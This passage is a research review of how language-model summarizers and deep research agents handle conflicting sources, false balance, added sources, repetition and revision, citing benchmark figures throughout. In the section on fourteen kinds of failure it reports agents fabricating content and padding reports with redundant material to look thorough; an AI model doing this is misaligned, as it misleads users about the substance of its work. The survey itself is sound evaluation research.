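Creanga and colleagues leave the decision to the model but change its instructions. They use Wikipedia, whose language editions can describe the same event very differently. They compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Wallachia and Hungary. Of 119 citations, only two appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian version of events, while the Hungarian article cited the two sides about equally.

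The summaries were based on the Romanian and Turkish articles about the Night Attack at Târgoviște in 1462, when Vlad the Impaler attacked the camp of Sultan Mehmed II. A model extracts the factual claims from both articles and pairs those that conflict, such as the claim that the attack was a victory and the claim that it was a failed assassination. It then writes a summary following one of four instructions. Another instance of a language model scores the results from 0 to 1.

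| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and say which source claims what | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model often adopted one side's account, for instance on whether the attack succeeded, even though an earlier step had extracted the conflicting claims. Extracting a disagreement evidently doesn't ensure that the summary presents both sides if the last instruction is simply to summarise.

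The perfect score for the fourth instruction deserves less weight because that instruction asks for exactly what the team defines as a neutral summary, one that represents the conflict and attributes the claims. The judge is therefore partly checking whether the model followed the instruction. The diplomat and the historian scored almost as well without being told to preserve conflict, and a test on one event can't separate 0.97 from 1.00. The test does suggest that the bare request to summarise is a poor default for contested history, and that several simple alternatives are better.

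Such instructions cannot recover a conflict when one source omits what the other reports. Over two decades, the Russian article on the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia barely mentioned deportations, while the Romanian article stressed them throughout. A step that looks for pairs of conflicting claims would find none here. The summary could mention the deportations without showing that one source had barely mentioned them.

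### One speaker for each document

A more elaborate way to keep positions apart is to process each source in a separate model call. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system modelled on a panel discussion. The system answers yes-or-no questions on which the documents disagree, such as whether law school is worth it.

A planner first chooses a few topics, such as cost and jobs. For each topic, a moderator picks the relevant documents and writes a question suited to each one. Each document has a "speaker" that retrieves its three most relevant passages and lists the facts that favour yes and the facts that favour no. The system records these facts in an outline with the document's number, then turns the outline into a summary with one paragraph per topic. Each speaker receives only its own document, so a long or forceful document can't crowd out the rest while the system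 collects the facts.

The team measured which documents each summary cited. It already knew which side every document took, so it could also measure how lopsided the citations were. If p is the share of cited documents on the yes side and q the share on the no side, the imbalance is:

p × ln(2p) + q × ln(2q)

This measure is 0 when the cited documents are evenly split between the two sides, about 0.13 when three are on one side and one is on the other, and about 0.69 when all are on one side. The table shows averages for 183 questions from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates, with about ten documents per question and three paragraphs per summary. All methods used the same GPT-4 model from November 2023, wrote three sentences per paragraph and were told to use as many documents as possible.

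| Method | Documents cited, whole summary | Documents cited, per paragraph | Imbalance, whole summary | Imbalance, per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Summary revised after each document | 62% | 47% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Documents summarised separately, then merged | 79% | 36% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Panel of speakers | 87% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.13 |

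The merged summaries were almost as balanced overall as the panel's, but their individual paragraphs were much more one-sided. For example, a summary can cite only opponents of law school in its paragraph on cost and only supporters in its paragraph on jobs. It then cites both sides equally overall, but the reader doesn't learn that people disagree about the cost.

In a study with 76 users, paragraphs from the panel scored 3.84 out of 5 for balance on the Debatepedia questions, compared with 3.10 for merged separate summaries and 2.78 for a single prompt. On a second set of questions, taken from web searches, the merged summaries scored 3.85, close to the panel's 3.93. Readability ratings were similar for all the methods.

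Balepur and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When one prompt handled extracts from all the documents, instead of each speaker answering alone, the share of documents represented under a topic in the outline fell from 79% to 47% on the web questions. In a version where every speaker answered, replacing the outline with ordinary paragraphs raised the imbalance per paragraph from 0.07 to 0.17. So it helps to read the documents separately and to keep the results in a structured list until the end. Aghaebe and colleagues' method also settles the content before writing, but it passes on one verdict per aspect, whereas the outline passes on the facts from both sides.

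The speaker labels are only 80% accurate, so the outline puts about one fact in five on the wrong side. Citation counts can also mislead. A sentence saying that law school affects people's earnings could cite a supporter and an opponent, and both documents would back it. The sentence would look well covered and perfectly balanced without telling the reader who thinks what. The users' ratings are better evidence on this point.

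The simplest option may be to keep opposing views in separate summaries. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a news-writing system that takes a social media discussion and writes one summary of the people who agree with a statement and another of those who disagree. It then combines the two into a third summary, which it can turn into a news article. Grammarly, a writing checker, scored the separate summaries 90.2 and 93.5 for fluency and the combined one 85.7. Placing the two summaries side by side scored 88.1, but given the uncertainty in these figures, this may not differ from the combined summary's score. Ghosh and colleagues report no scores for whether the combined summary preserves both viewpoints. Their instructions for combining the summaries include removing emotionally charged phrases, which could also remove how strongly people feel.

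### One opinion counted as several

Keeping positions apart can go too far. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell how many different opinions a text contains. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating site, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one five ways in the style of Reddit comments. They then combined several rewrites into a paragraph and asked 12 models to count the distinct opinions.

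The best model, QwQ-32B, gave the right number for 36.2% of 500 paragraphs. All 12 models failed on 47 paragraphs, giving 564 wrong answers. Of these, 71.5% were too high, 24.6% were too low, and the rest were invalid. These shares apply only to the hardest paragraphs, not to the models' errors in general. In one paragraph, eight passages expressed only four opinions. Four of the passages said, in different words, that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity.

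Relying too much on wording could explain both this error and its apparent opposite in the casualty example, where the model lost a difference that mattered. Two different death tolls look alike, while two versions of one complaint can look like separate complaints. Nie and colleagues suspect that surface differences cause the models to miscount, but they didn't study summaries.

A summariser that splits opinions in this way can repeat itself or, worse, report a disagreement that doesn't exist, for example by attributing one version of the complaint about schools to "some parents" and another to "others". An instruction to preserve conflict might make false disagreements more likely, since it implies that the sources conflict, but none of these studies tests that.

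The correct count is open to argument. People got it right only 44.0% of the time, and their answers were off by an average of 1.01, slightly more than those of GPT-4o-mini. The rewrites add details and examples that the original opinion didn't contain. A model that counts such an addition as a new opinion is marked wrong under the scoring key, though its count may be defensible. The models tested are older than those of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

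In another task, the models had to say whether a paragraph was mainly for or against a claim. GPT-4o did best of the models with 76.4%, while people reached 85.6%. All the models failed on 34 paragraphs, 20 of which conceded a point before arguing the opposite. Several arguments for legalising cannabis, for example, began by admitting health risks or high taxes. A system that sorts sources into two camps before summarising them could mistake such an author for an opponent. The summary would then include a real disagreement but attribute the wrong view to that author.

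### When one side is wrong

Reporting both sides can also mislead readers if one side is mistaken. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible although the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. It traces the fault to the good journalistic habit of giving both sides, which suits matters of opinion but which people also apply to facts that anyone can check. One of its examples is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. It also cites research in which false claims swayed an audience even when a fact-check accompanied them, so adding a correction may not undo the harm.

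The systems described above mostly avoid the problem by assuming it does not arise. Balepur and colleagues restrict their system to questions with equally valid answers on both sides, and give "Is the earth flat?" as an example of one to exclude. They also assume that the documents are factual and written in good faith. Neither condition is guaranteed when a person asks a search assistant a question.

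Sources on even a legitimate question can include claims that are no longer true. In the team's sample outline on whether electric vehicles are beneficial, one argument against them is that the EV1, an early General Motors model, needed 1,175 pounds of lead-acid batteries to travel 90 miles. A balanced summary could present this as if it contradicted the merits of modern cars. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) treats conflicts caused by the passage of time, like those caused by misinformation, as having a correct answer, and scores models on whether they find it. It measures balance only in summaries whose sources are all equally valid.

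That measure estimates how much each source contributed to the summary and scores how unequal the contributions are, from 0 if all sources contributed equally to 1 if a single source supplied everything. If the two casualty sources contributed 90% and 10%, the score would be 0.8, which is very uneven. But if the figure of 1,500 was a misprint, this uneven summary would be better than an even one.

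Creanga and colleagues similarly distinguish disagreements over interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from contradictions over facts. They argue that a summary should report factual contradictions, because the discrepancy is itself part of the historical record, but shouldn't imply that both versions are equally good. They add that future systems need rigorous fact-checking, which their own system doesn't do, for cases where one version is demonstrably pseudohistory.

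*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists false balance, false consensus and vague sourcing as separate faults, so a summary can avoid one and still have another. A prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) asks for a careful report that acknowledges conflicting views and attributes claims to documents, and it recommends the phrase "some sources suggest" for uncertain evidence. Without a named source, that phrase is close to "critics say", which the first paper classes as vague sourcing. Readers who see "some sources suggest 1,500" can tell that there is a conflict but can't judge which source is more credible.

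*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tries to handle both dangers in one instruction. The model should weigh the strongest evidence on each side and not be swayed by a document's length or forceful language. It should report disagreement if the question is genuinely contested. This is sensible advice, but the model still has to judge, while writing, whether the question is genuinely contested.

Models that make such judgements may not do so openly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes several ways a model's output can depart from a document's claim. The model may replace "proved" with "suggests", insert a word such as "debunked", or report the claim accurately and then contradict it. All of these are unfaithful to the document, but an added contradiction is less bad for the reader because it is visible. Someone who reads "suggests" can't tell that the author wrote "proved".

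A better summary would give both casualty figures and name the source of each. If another source had a muster roll showing that the army had only 4,000 men, the summary should cite it in the next sentence so the reader could see why 15,000 can't be right.

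## Adding more sources

Three of the 13 people Bian and colleagues interviewed about the phone assistant thought adding sources would reduce the bias of relying on just one. They had in mind "soft ads", advertisements written to look like ordinary posts. If an assistant reads only one post about a phone, and the phone's maker paid for it, the report will repeat the maker's claims. One of the three, P7, also warned about blurred viewpoints. None of the three DroidRetriever studies tested these opinions by varying the number of sources.

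Adding sources improves a summary only if the new sources contain key points that the earlier ones lacked, the model identifies those points, and the summary has room for them.

### Do new sources contain new points?

Ten articles usually contain less than five times as much useful information as two. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) built sets of two to ten documents from a collection that lists each document's key points. The models had to summarise one subtopic, so only some of the key points were relevant. The table gives averages for the news articles.

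| Articles in the set | Length in tokens | All key points | Relevant key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,766 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2,627 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3,523 | 18.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,364 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 8,644 | 34.5 | 9.2 |

Going from two articles to ten gave the model five times as much to read but less than twice as many relevant points. The share of key points that were relevant fell from 46% to 27%. In a matching set of conversations, the number of relevant points grew faster, from 2.0 to 5.9. The exact figures depend on how the collection was made, because GPT-4o wrote the documents under instructions that ensured points recurred across them. Real web pages may overlap less, or much more if they all copy one press release.

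The number of sources is therefore a poor guide to what they add. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) compared two ways of judging a set of search results, by how relevant the documents are and by how many different aspects of the question they cover together. The second better predicted how well the final text covered the key points, especially for complex questions. For example, ten pages about a phone's battery could all be highly relevant to a question about the phone and still leave out its camera. Questions also vary in how many key points they require, from 3 to 62 in one of the datasets in *CoverageBench* (2026). A long document is likely to contain more of these points than a short one.

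Adding sources helps against disguised advertising only if the sources are independent. Suppose the assistant adds nine posts to the first one, and the product's maker paid for eight of them. A system that treats repetition as a sign of importance will rank the maker's claims even higher and may leave out the one unpaid complaint.

When Belem and colleagues told models to keep only claims that at least two sources make, the average error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In the two-article summaries they checked by hand, between 59% and 67% of the errors were points that only one article made. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would keep a claim made in two paid posts and drop a complaint made in only one source.

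### Does the model use them?

Belem and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o, sets of two to ten documents, with 500 sets of each size. Coverage generally fell as the sets grew. The error rate mostly varied by no more than five percentage points, although it rose by up to ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This rate counts every statement that matches no relevant key point, including repeats and empty generalities. Fabrications made up at most 9% of the errors in the news summaries they checked by hand. Extra documents thus mainly caused omissions, and someone checking the summaries sentence by sentence would have noticed little change.

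With two documents, the models tended to list more points than were relevant. As more documents were added, the summaries didn't grow enough to keep up. They ended up listing fewer points than were relevant, and the share of relevant points they covered fell. The models are from 2024, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

Adding documents also made the models less likely to report that they had found nothing. In 250 cases, Belem and colleagues asked about a subtopic that none of the documents discussed and instructed the models to write "No insights found". GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway about 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 79%. Llama 3.1 was the least affected. A user who adds sources because the first few didn't answer the question may therefore get a summary that seems to answer it, even when none of the sources do.

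### More sources or just more text?

Ten documents are also longer than two, so the fall in coverage could come from the length of the input rather than the number of documents. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors in *More Documents, Same Length*. They used questions that a reader can answer only by combining facts, such as what the average summer temperature is in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four contained the necessary facts, and the rest were on related subjects.

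The team reduced the number of paragraphs from 20 to 15, 10, 8 and then only the two to four necessary ones. Each time, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia pages to keep the total length the same. They also kept the necessary facts in similar positions, so position is unlikely to explain the results. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally scored 5% to 10% better with fewer paragraphs, while Qwen2 hardly changed.

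The kind of extra document mattered too. When the unnecessary paragraphs came from random Wikipedia pages, the larger models did better as the number of documents rose. Pages that are close to the subject but don't help seem to hurt a model's performance more than unrelated pages do, which is a problem because search engines are designed to return pages close to the subject.

This experiment measures one harm of adding documents but can't show whether the benefits outweigh it. The necessary paragraphs already contained the whole answer, so the others could only distract from it. In summarization, an extra article may contain a key point that no other source has.

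*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) shows both effects, again in question answering. With a good search program, giving the model more passages first improved its answers and then made them worse. With a weaker program, the improvement was steadier but could be small. The good program had probably found most of the useful passages early, so most of the later ones only looked relevant.

Longer sources also make AI summaries worse, even when there is only one source. Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries of scientific papers, which they divided into three equal groups by length. The table shows how much higher the human summaries scored than the models' average on a five-point scale.

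| Papers | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.18 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Middle third | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.54 | +0.57 | +0.13 |

The lead of human-written summaries in informativeness tripled, even though each summary still covered a single source. The scores appear to come from LLM judges, and long papers may be harder to summarise for other reasons. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) found a similar decline on long documents with text and images. GPT-5's score for word overlap with a reference summary fell from a peak of 0.37 to 0.29 on the longest documents, which had about 64,000 tokens.

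Some models in that test declined much less, and a small one trained for long documents scored as well on the longest as on the shortest. Another accepted only 32,000 tokens, and its summaries became less complete because the documents had to be cut to fit. If a user adds sources beyond such a limit, the model never receives the last ones.

### Does the summary have room?

Suppose some phone reviews contain eight key points and a summary has room for six. Its coverage is 6/8, or 75%. The user then adds reviews that bring the total to 20 key points, but the summary still holds six. Coverage falls to 6/20, or 30%, although the summary is no worse and may be word for word the same.

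The summary could also have improved. If one of its six points is now a battery recall that only a new review mentions, the buyer is better off, but coverage is still 30%. To get back to 75%, the summary would need 15 points.

Measuring coverage of the original list separately helps to distinguish lack of room from other faults. If the new summary contains four of the original eight points and two new ones, it covers 30% of the full list and 50% of the original list. Adding sources has displaced two points that the earlier summary contained, and whether that is a loss depends on which points they were.

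Models don't reliably match the length of a summary to how much there is to report. In early trials, Belem and colleagues set a limit of 300 words, which was enough for all the relevant points in their news sets. Most of the models used much of that space even when they had little to report, and their summaries of the smallest sets ran up to 200 words longer than the reference list. Asking instead for a "concise and clear" summary shortened the summaries by 50 to 150 words. The main experiment used the same instruction, and there the models listed too few points for the larger sets. A system that extracts the key points before writing could set the length from their number, which would avoid both faults.

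### Why some scores rise with more sources

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested inputs of 10 to 300 opinions, with three summaries per model at each size. The average of the four quality scores rose with more input, but only up to about 100 opinions. The team concludes that models fail to make use of larger sets.

That conclusion may be too harsh, because the trained judge scored each summary only against the opinions that went into it. A summary of 300 opinions was scored against three times as many opinions as a summary of 100, and on average it did equally well. The later opinions may also have mostly repeated the earlier ones, which would have left little to gain from adding them.

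The rise in scores up to 100 opinions is harder to explain, because a summary of ten opinions can mention every one and so should represent its contributors very well. The gain may have come from the scores for informativeness or policy approval, but an average over four qualities can't show this. Scoring every summary against the same 300 opinions would show whether a larger input helps the public as a whole.

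Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, found opposite trends on two datasets. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to pay attention to every source. A larger model extracts topic phrases from each source and from the summary, and a formula compares them:

reward for one source = 2 × C × P / (C + P)

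C is high if every topic in the source has a close match in the summary, and P is high if every topic in the summary has a close match in the source. The model's reward is the average over all sources. If three sources score 0.6 and a fourth, which the summary ignores, scores 0.2, the average is 0.5. A separate reward pushes all summaries towards the same length, however many sources there are.

On Multi-News, where a summary draws on 2.7 articles on average, scores fell as the number of articles rose, though the specially trained models were more stable than the others. Multi-XScience asks for the related-work paragraph of a scientific paper, written from its abstract and those of the papers it cites. On this task, the same specially trained models improved with more sources, while the model without special training did not. Abstracts are short and the paragraph is supposed to discuss the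 cited papers, so an additional abstract usually contains material that belongs in it, while an additional news article may only retell the story.

Neither trend shows what happens when someone adds a source to an existing set. Li and colleagues grouped different test items by number of sources, and a story with many articles may be more complicated. Their score also measures word overlap with a human-written summary, not the number of key points covered. A cleaner test would add articles to the same story one at a time, keep the summary's length fixed in one version and let it grow in another, and score both versions against the original list of key points and the expanded one.

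### When another source is worth adding

Sometimes the point missing from a summary is already in the sources. In *Multi2*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the articles the same and varied how many drafts a model wrote from them. The model wrote each draft from a differently worded prompt, then combined the drafts into a final summary with the articles still available. With GPT-4o mini on Multi-News, coverage rose from 47.1% for a single summary to 52.4% with two drafts and 54.6% with six.

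Combining six drafts without access to the articles gave 51.7% coverage, while picking the best of the six gave 48.3%. Most of the gain had appeared by the fifth draft. The coverage score doesn't penalise length, so longer final summaries could explain part of the gain. Even so, the model recovered key points it had missed in articles it already had. If a shopping assistant's report omits a discount shown on a captured screen, the shopper should have the assistant reread that screen before opening a third shop.

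Another source is most useful when the user can name the gap it would fill, such as the second delivery app or the side of a dispute that the report leaves out. The assistant must also reach that source and not silently substitute another. Another page on the same subject is less useful because it may add loosely related material and take up space without contributing a key point. It also takes time. In DroidRetriever's second study, about a tenth of users' interventions were to stop redundant steps, such as exploring further after they already had a satisfactory result, and these interventions took longer than any other kind.

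P7's worry about blurred viewpoints becomes more serious with more sources. Levy and colleagues suggest that future models could benefit from identifying and discarding conflicting information. This may suit a question with one correct answer, but in a summary of reviews it would remove the disagreement that the reader needs to see.

A short summary can name three reviewers and report what each thought of the battery, but for thirty it needs a count, such as "21 of 30 reviewers got through a full day", with a link to the reviews on each side. The count should be of independent authors, not posts, and should leave out paid posts wherever the assistant can identify them. Otherwise, twenty copies of one advertisement would count for more than reviews from ten buyers.

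## Long reports by research agents

A research agent searches the web, reads the pages it finds and writes a report of several thousand words. Unlike a short summary, which has to leave points out for lack of room, a report of this length has space to fill. The agent can still omit a key point, but it can also pad the report with general remarks or repeat a finding in different chapters.

The way research agents divide up the work adds to the risk of repetition. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of Open Deep Research, an open-source agent from LangChain. A planner writes a brief, a supervisor splits it into subtasks, several researchers search in parallel, and a reporter turns their notes into one text. Suppose one researcher looks into the purchase price of heat pumps, another into government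 policy, and a third into why households hesitate to buy them. All three report the same €5,000 subsidy. Unless something merges their notes, the subsidy may well appear in three sections, because it is relevant to each.

### Length and repetition

Fan and colleagues tested four commercial agents in August and early September 2025 with their paragraph-by-paragraph scoring, in which 4 means no repetition. Each agent wrote 100 reports, which GPT-4o scored.

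| Agent | Average length in tokens | Absence of repetition (out of 4) | Comprehensiveness (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 | 3.16 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 3.65 |

The shortest reports were the least repetitive but also the least comprehensive. Gemini's were the longest and most repetitive, yet they scored lower on comprehensiveness than Qwen's, which were about 40% shorter. OpenAI's reports were a quarter longer than Qwen's but no more repetitive. Four agents are too few to separate the effect of length from that of other differences between them.

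A score of 3.15 is close to a 3, which *Nomad*, adapting the same scale, labels "slight repetition". But the same average means more repetition for the reader of a longer report. If one in ten pairs of paragraphs overlaps, each paragraph overlaps with about one other in a ten-paragraph report and about four others in a 40-paragraph report.

Fan and colleagues attribute the repetition to agents relying on too few sources and reusing them across sections with small changes in wording or angle. This makes the report longer but adds little information.

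### Fourteen kinds of failure

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents DEFT, a classification of errors built from about 1,000 reports by research agents. Repetition is one of its 14 categories. The agents were answering 100 research questions that experts had expanded with instructions on matters such as length, field and format.

The team started with three categories and derived the rest of the scheme from the agents' output. Five language models from different companies examined the work of nine agents and named the faults they found. The team merged names with similar meanings and dropped rare ones, which left 51 names. People and models then grouped these into broader categories over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours settling their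 differences and refining the definitions.

As a check, the team analysed 36 records from two further agents and found no failure that needed a new category. Four experts labelled reports by those two agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled them separately. Agreement was 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team breaks these figures down only by broad stage, so they don't show how reliably anyone recognises repetition.

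| Stage | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Reasoning | Misunderstood request | 10.55% |
| Reasoning | Rigid plan | 5.60% |
| Reasoning | Narrow scope | 0.90% |
| Retrieval | Too little information gathered | 16.30% |
| Retrieval | Sources or facts not verified | 8.72% |
| Retrieval | Poor integration of sources | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Information presented without regard to reliability or need | 2.91% |
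| Retrieval | Poor handling of information found | 2.26% |
| Writing | Fabrication | 18.95% |
| Writing | Wrong style, format or content type | 10.73% |
| Writing | Lack of rigour | 4.31% |
| Writing | Redundant content | 2.51% |
| Writing | Disordered structure | 2.26% |

The 2.51% is a share of failures, and one report can contain several, so it does not mean that one report in 40 repeats itself. The category also covers only cases where an agent piles up redundant material to fill gaps or look thorough, which is a worse fault than the slight overlap that Fan and colleagues mostly measured.

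Of the two retrieval failures most relevant to omissions, failing to gather enough information was about seven times as common as mishandling information the agent had found. One agent, asked to review research on gene transfer from 2016 to 2025, cited mostly work from 2015 or earlier, a problem that better writing could not have fixed. By contrast, Gemini's agent had the right source for a report on the carbon strips that carry current to metro trains. It cited a paper about wear on a metro line, but based its market estimate on how often high-speed trains need new strips.

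Poor integration can also leave gaps. A report on tablet computers claimed to cover more than 25 devices, but its specification tables listed only 14. The tables left out some of the devices that mattered most in the report's later comparison.

DEFT has no category for blurred viewpoints. The closest category, poor integration, is defined by contradictions, inconsistencies and unsupported claims that remain in the report, but a sentence that blends two authors' opinions into one contains no contradiction.

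### One policy in three chapters

The team's main example of repetition is a report on AI-generated material in schools. The task required at least 10,000 words and the usual chapters of a research paper. The agent, OpenManus running on GPT-4o, used policy guidance from UNESCO and the OECD to justify its method. It then repeated the guidance almost word for word in the results to support its proposals, and used it again in the discussion to argue for training teachers. Each time, it gave the same advice to train staff, protect data, respect local culture and treat pupils fairly.

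Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent could not carry out the case studies, surveys or interviews such a paper needs, so it kept reusing the few authoritative texts it had. The required length probably made this worse. A person could have submitted 3,000 words and explained why, but the agent filled every chapter. Agents short of material may also invent it, and the team found that fabrication and poor information gathering tended to occur together.

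Repetition tended to occur with poor integration and disordered structure. The team describes such clusters as pathways by which failures spread and takes them as evidence of real mechanisms. The heat pump example suggests how poor integration could lead to repetition, since an agent that never combines its researchers' notes cannot detect that the subsidy appears three times.

However, a correlation can't establish that order of events. An outline with two sections on nearly the same subject would cause repetition even if the agent had combined its sources well. A 10,000-word requirement or a weak model could produce all three faults at once. The people labelling the reports could also add to the correlation, because anyone who has struggled through a rambling report is likely to mark it down on several counts. A better test of the explanation would be to give an agent the same notes twice,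 once with the duplicates merged.

### Conflicts the agents passed over

Readers can't tell from a finished report whether the agent found a disagreement and ignored it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines traces, which record each search, each page opened and the agent's reasoning. The researchers ran two agents on 100 tasks each and had GPT-5 check the traces for three faults. A single report could have more than one.

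| Reports out of 100 | Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, using Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Made claims that the retrieved evidence did not support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Had none of these faults | 44 | 13 |

When agents neglected conflicts between sources, their reports usually had other errors too. All ten of Open Deep Research's cases also drifted from the request, and nine contained unsupported claims. Of Step Deep Research's 23 cases, 18 contained unsupported claims. An agent that settles a conflict by accepting the first source it read may well mishandle evidence in other ways.

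The two agents differ in both design and model, so the table can't show which accounts for the gap between 10 and 23. GPT-5 also judged both sets of reports, one of which it had written itself, and this may have favoured Open Deep Research. The first row combines two different faults, reading only one side of a dispute and reading both sides but reporting only one.

Both counts are surprisingly low compared with Guan's result for news articles, where a single prompt left most conflicts unreported. Guan had a list of conflicts to check against, whereas Yu and colleagues' judge had to notice them in a long trace and may have missed many. Some of the research questions may also have produced few conflicting sources.

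### Missing details and few references

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent agents in August 2026 on 203 practical tasks, such as researching a competitor or collecting government data. Experts wrote roughly 20 requirements for each task, many with exact figures or dates, and weighted them by importance. GPT-5.6 Sol met 63.4% of the weighted requirements and Claude Opus 5 met 56.1%. The other ten all scored below 50%.

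The study lists missing details as one of three recurring failures. A report can read well and cover the broad subject while leaving out a company, figure, date or source that the user asked for. The study doesn't count these omissions separately. The best agent failed to meet 36.6% of the requirements, but that figure also reflects wrong facts, data from the wrong period, and runs in which the agent asked the user a question and stopped because nobody replied. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human experts on about 84% of the requirements in a sample.

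Longer reports tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.60), but Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with about 10,000 characters per report, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.1% with about 12,000. Scores correlated more strongly (0.76) with the number of steps an agent took, such as searching or opening a page. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps per task, whereas GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1%. This fits DEFT's finding that agents often gather too little information, although comparing different models can't show that more searching would improve any one of them.

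In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote expert reports on 50 subjects. The research agents scored poorly on the number of references, which the team takes as a sign that they rely on few sources. That would help explain the repetition if agents recycle the few sources they have, as Fan and colleagues think. A short reference list doesn't prove that they do, because a report can use three sources without repeating any of them.

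Searching also seemed to make reports less well organised. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.89 out of 10 for structure when it wrote from its own knowledge, 6.15 with web search and 5.89 as a full research agent. Qwen3-235B scored 6.65, 5.76 and 5.12 in the same three setups. GPT-5.2 barely changed, scoring 7.20 without web search and 7.13 with it. Han and colleagues suggest that varied outside material can make the question and the line of argument less clear. But reports written without search scored far worse on evidence, so the better structure does not justify giving it up.

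### What feedback recovers and what rewriting loses

A reader who spots a gap can ask the agent to revise its report. Sabharwal and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, using three models with Open Deep Research. A judge marked each report against a list of requirements. Another model then turned the results into general advice, such as which areas to investigate further and what kinds of source to consult, without listing the missing facts. For comparison, the agents also revised their first reports without advice.

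The first figure in each cell below is the share of previously unmet requirements that the revision met. The second is the share of previously met requirements that the revision no longer met.

| Model | Revision without advice | First revision with advice | Second revision with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15% / 13% | 35% / 15% | 27% / 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% / 15% | 37% / 17% | 27% / 24% |
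| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26% / 16% | 40% / 13% | 32% / 9% |

Without advice, the agents searched more, but their reports barely improved. DeepSeek's revisions met 199 more requirements across all the tasks but no longer met 198 that earlier drafts had met. One round of advice raised the overall scores by 8 to 15 points out of 100. The second round helped DeepSeek again, did little for GPT-4.1 mini and made GPT-4.1's reports worse. In that round, GPT-4.1's reports met another 219 requirements but no longer met 281 that they had met before.

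The losses arise because Open Deep Research repeats the research and writes a new report every time. In the second round with advice, GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of the web addresses it had cited before and under 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek kept 54% of the addresses and 27% of the sequences, which probably explains why it lost so much less. In a task on the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, GPT-4.1 followed the advice and found a cash-flow figure it had missed, but the new version dropped a $500 million debt that the first had listed and replaced a correct profit figure with a wrong one.

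Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, gave five agents more specific feedback. When the researchers pointed out one missing item, the agents added it more than 90% of the time. This is much higher than the 35% to 40% in the other study, but here the agents didn't have to work out for themselves what was missing. The revisions also worsened the reports' coverage of 24% to 39% of the requirements that they had already covered fully or in part.

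Requests to add bullet points, improve the sections or put a short summary at the top concerned only form, but they still damaged 14% to 28% of the existing content. A user who tells an agent to remove repetition might therefore also lose some key points.

Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by having a separate language model, one good at following instructions, revise the reports. When the feedback was about a missing item, the share of damaged requirements fell from 29.6% to 10.7% for OpenAI's agent and from 25.6% to 9.5% for DR Tulu, an open-source one. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan also helped, though less. The separate model helped little when the feedback was about form, and citations still got worse. For OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 22 when the agent revised the report itself.

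Raising several problems in one message is an easy precaution, since the agents damaged less of the existing report when a message listed more missing items. However, both studies drew their feedback from the marking scheme, and an ordinary reader doesn't have such a list of what the report should contain.

### Preventing repetition

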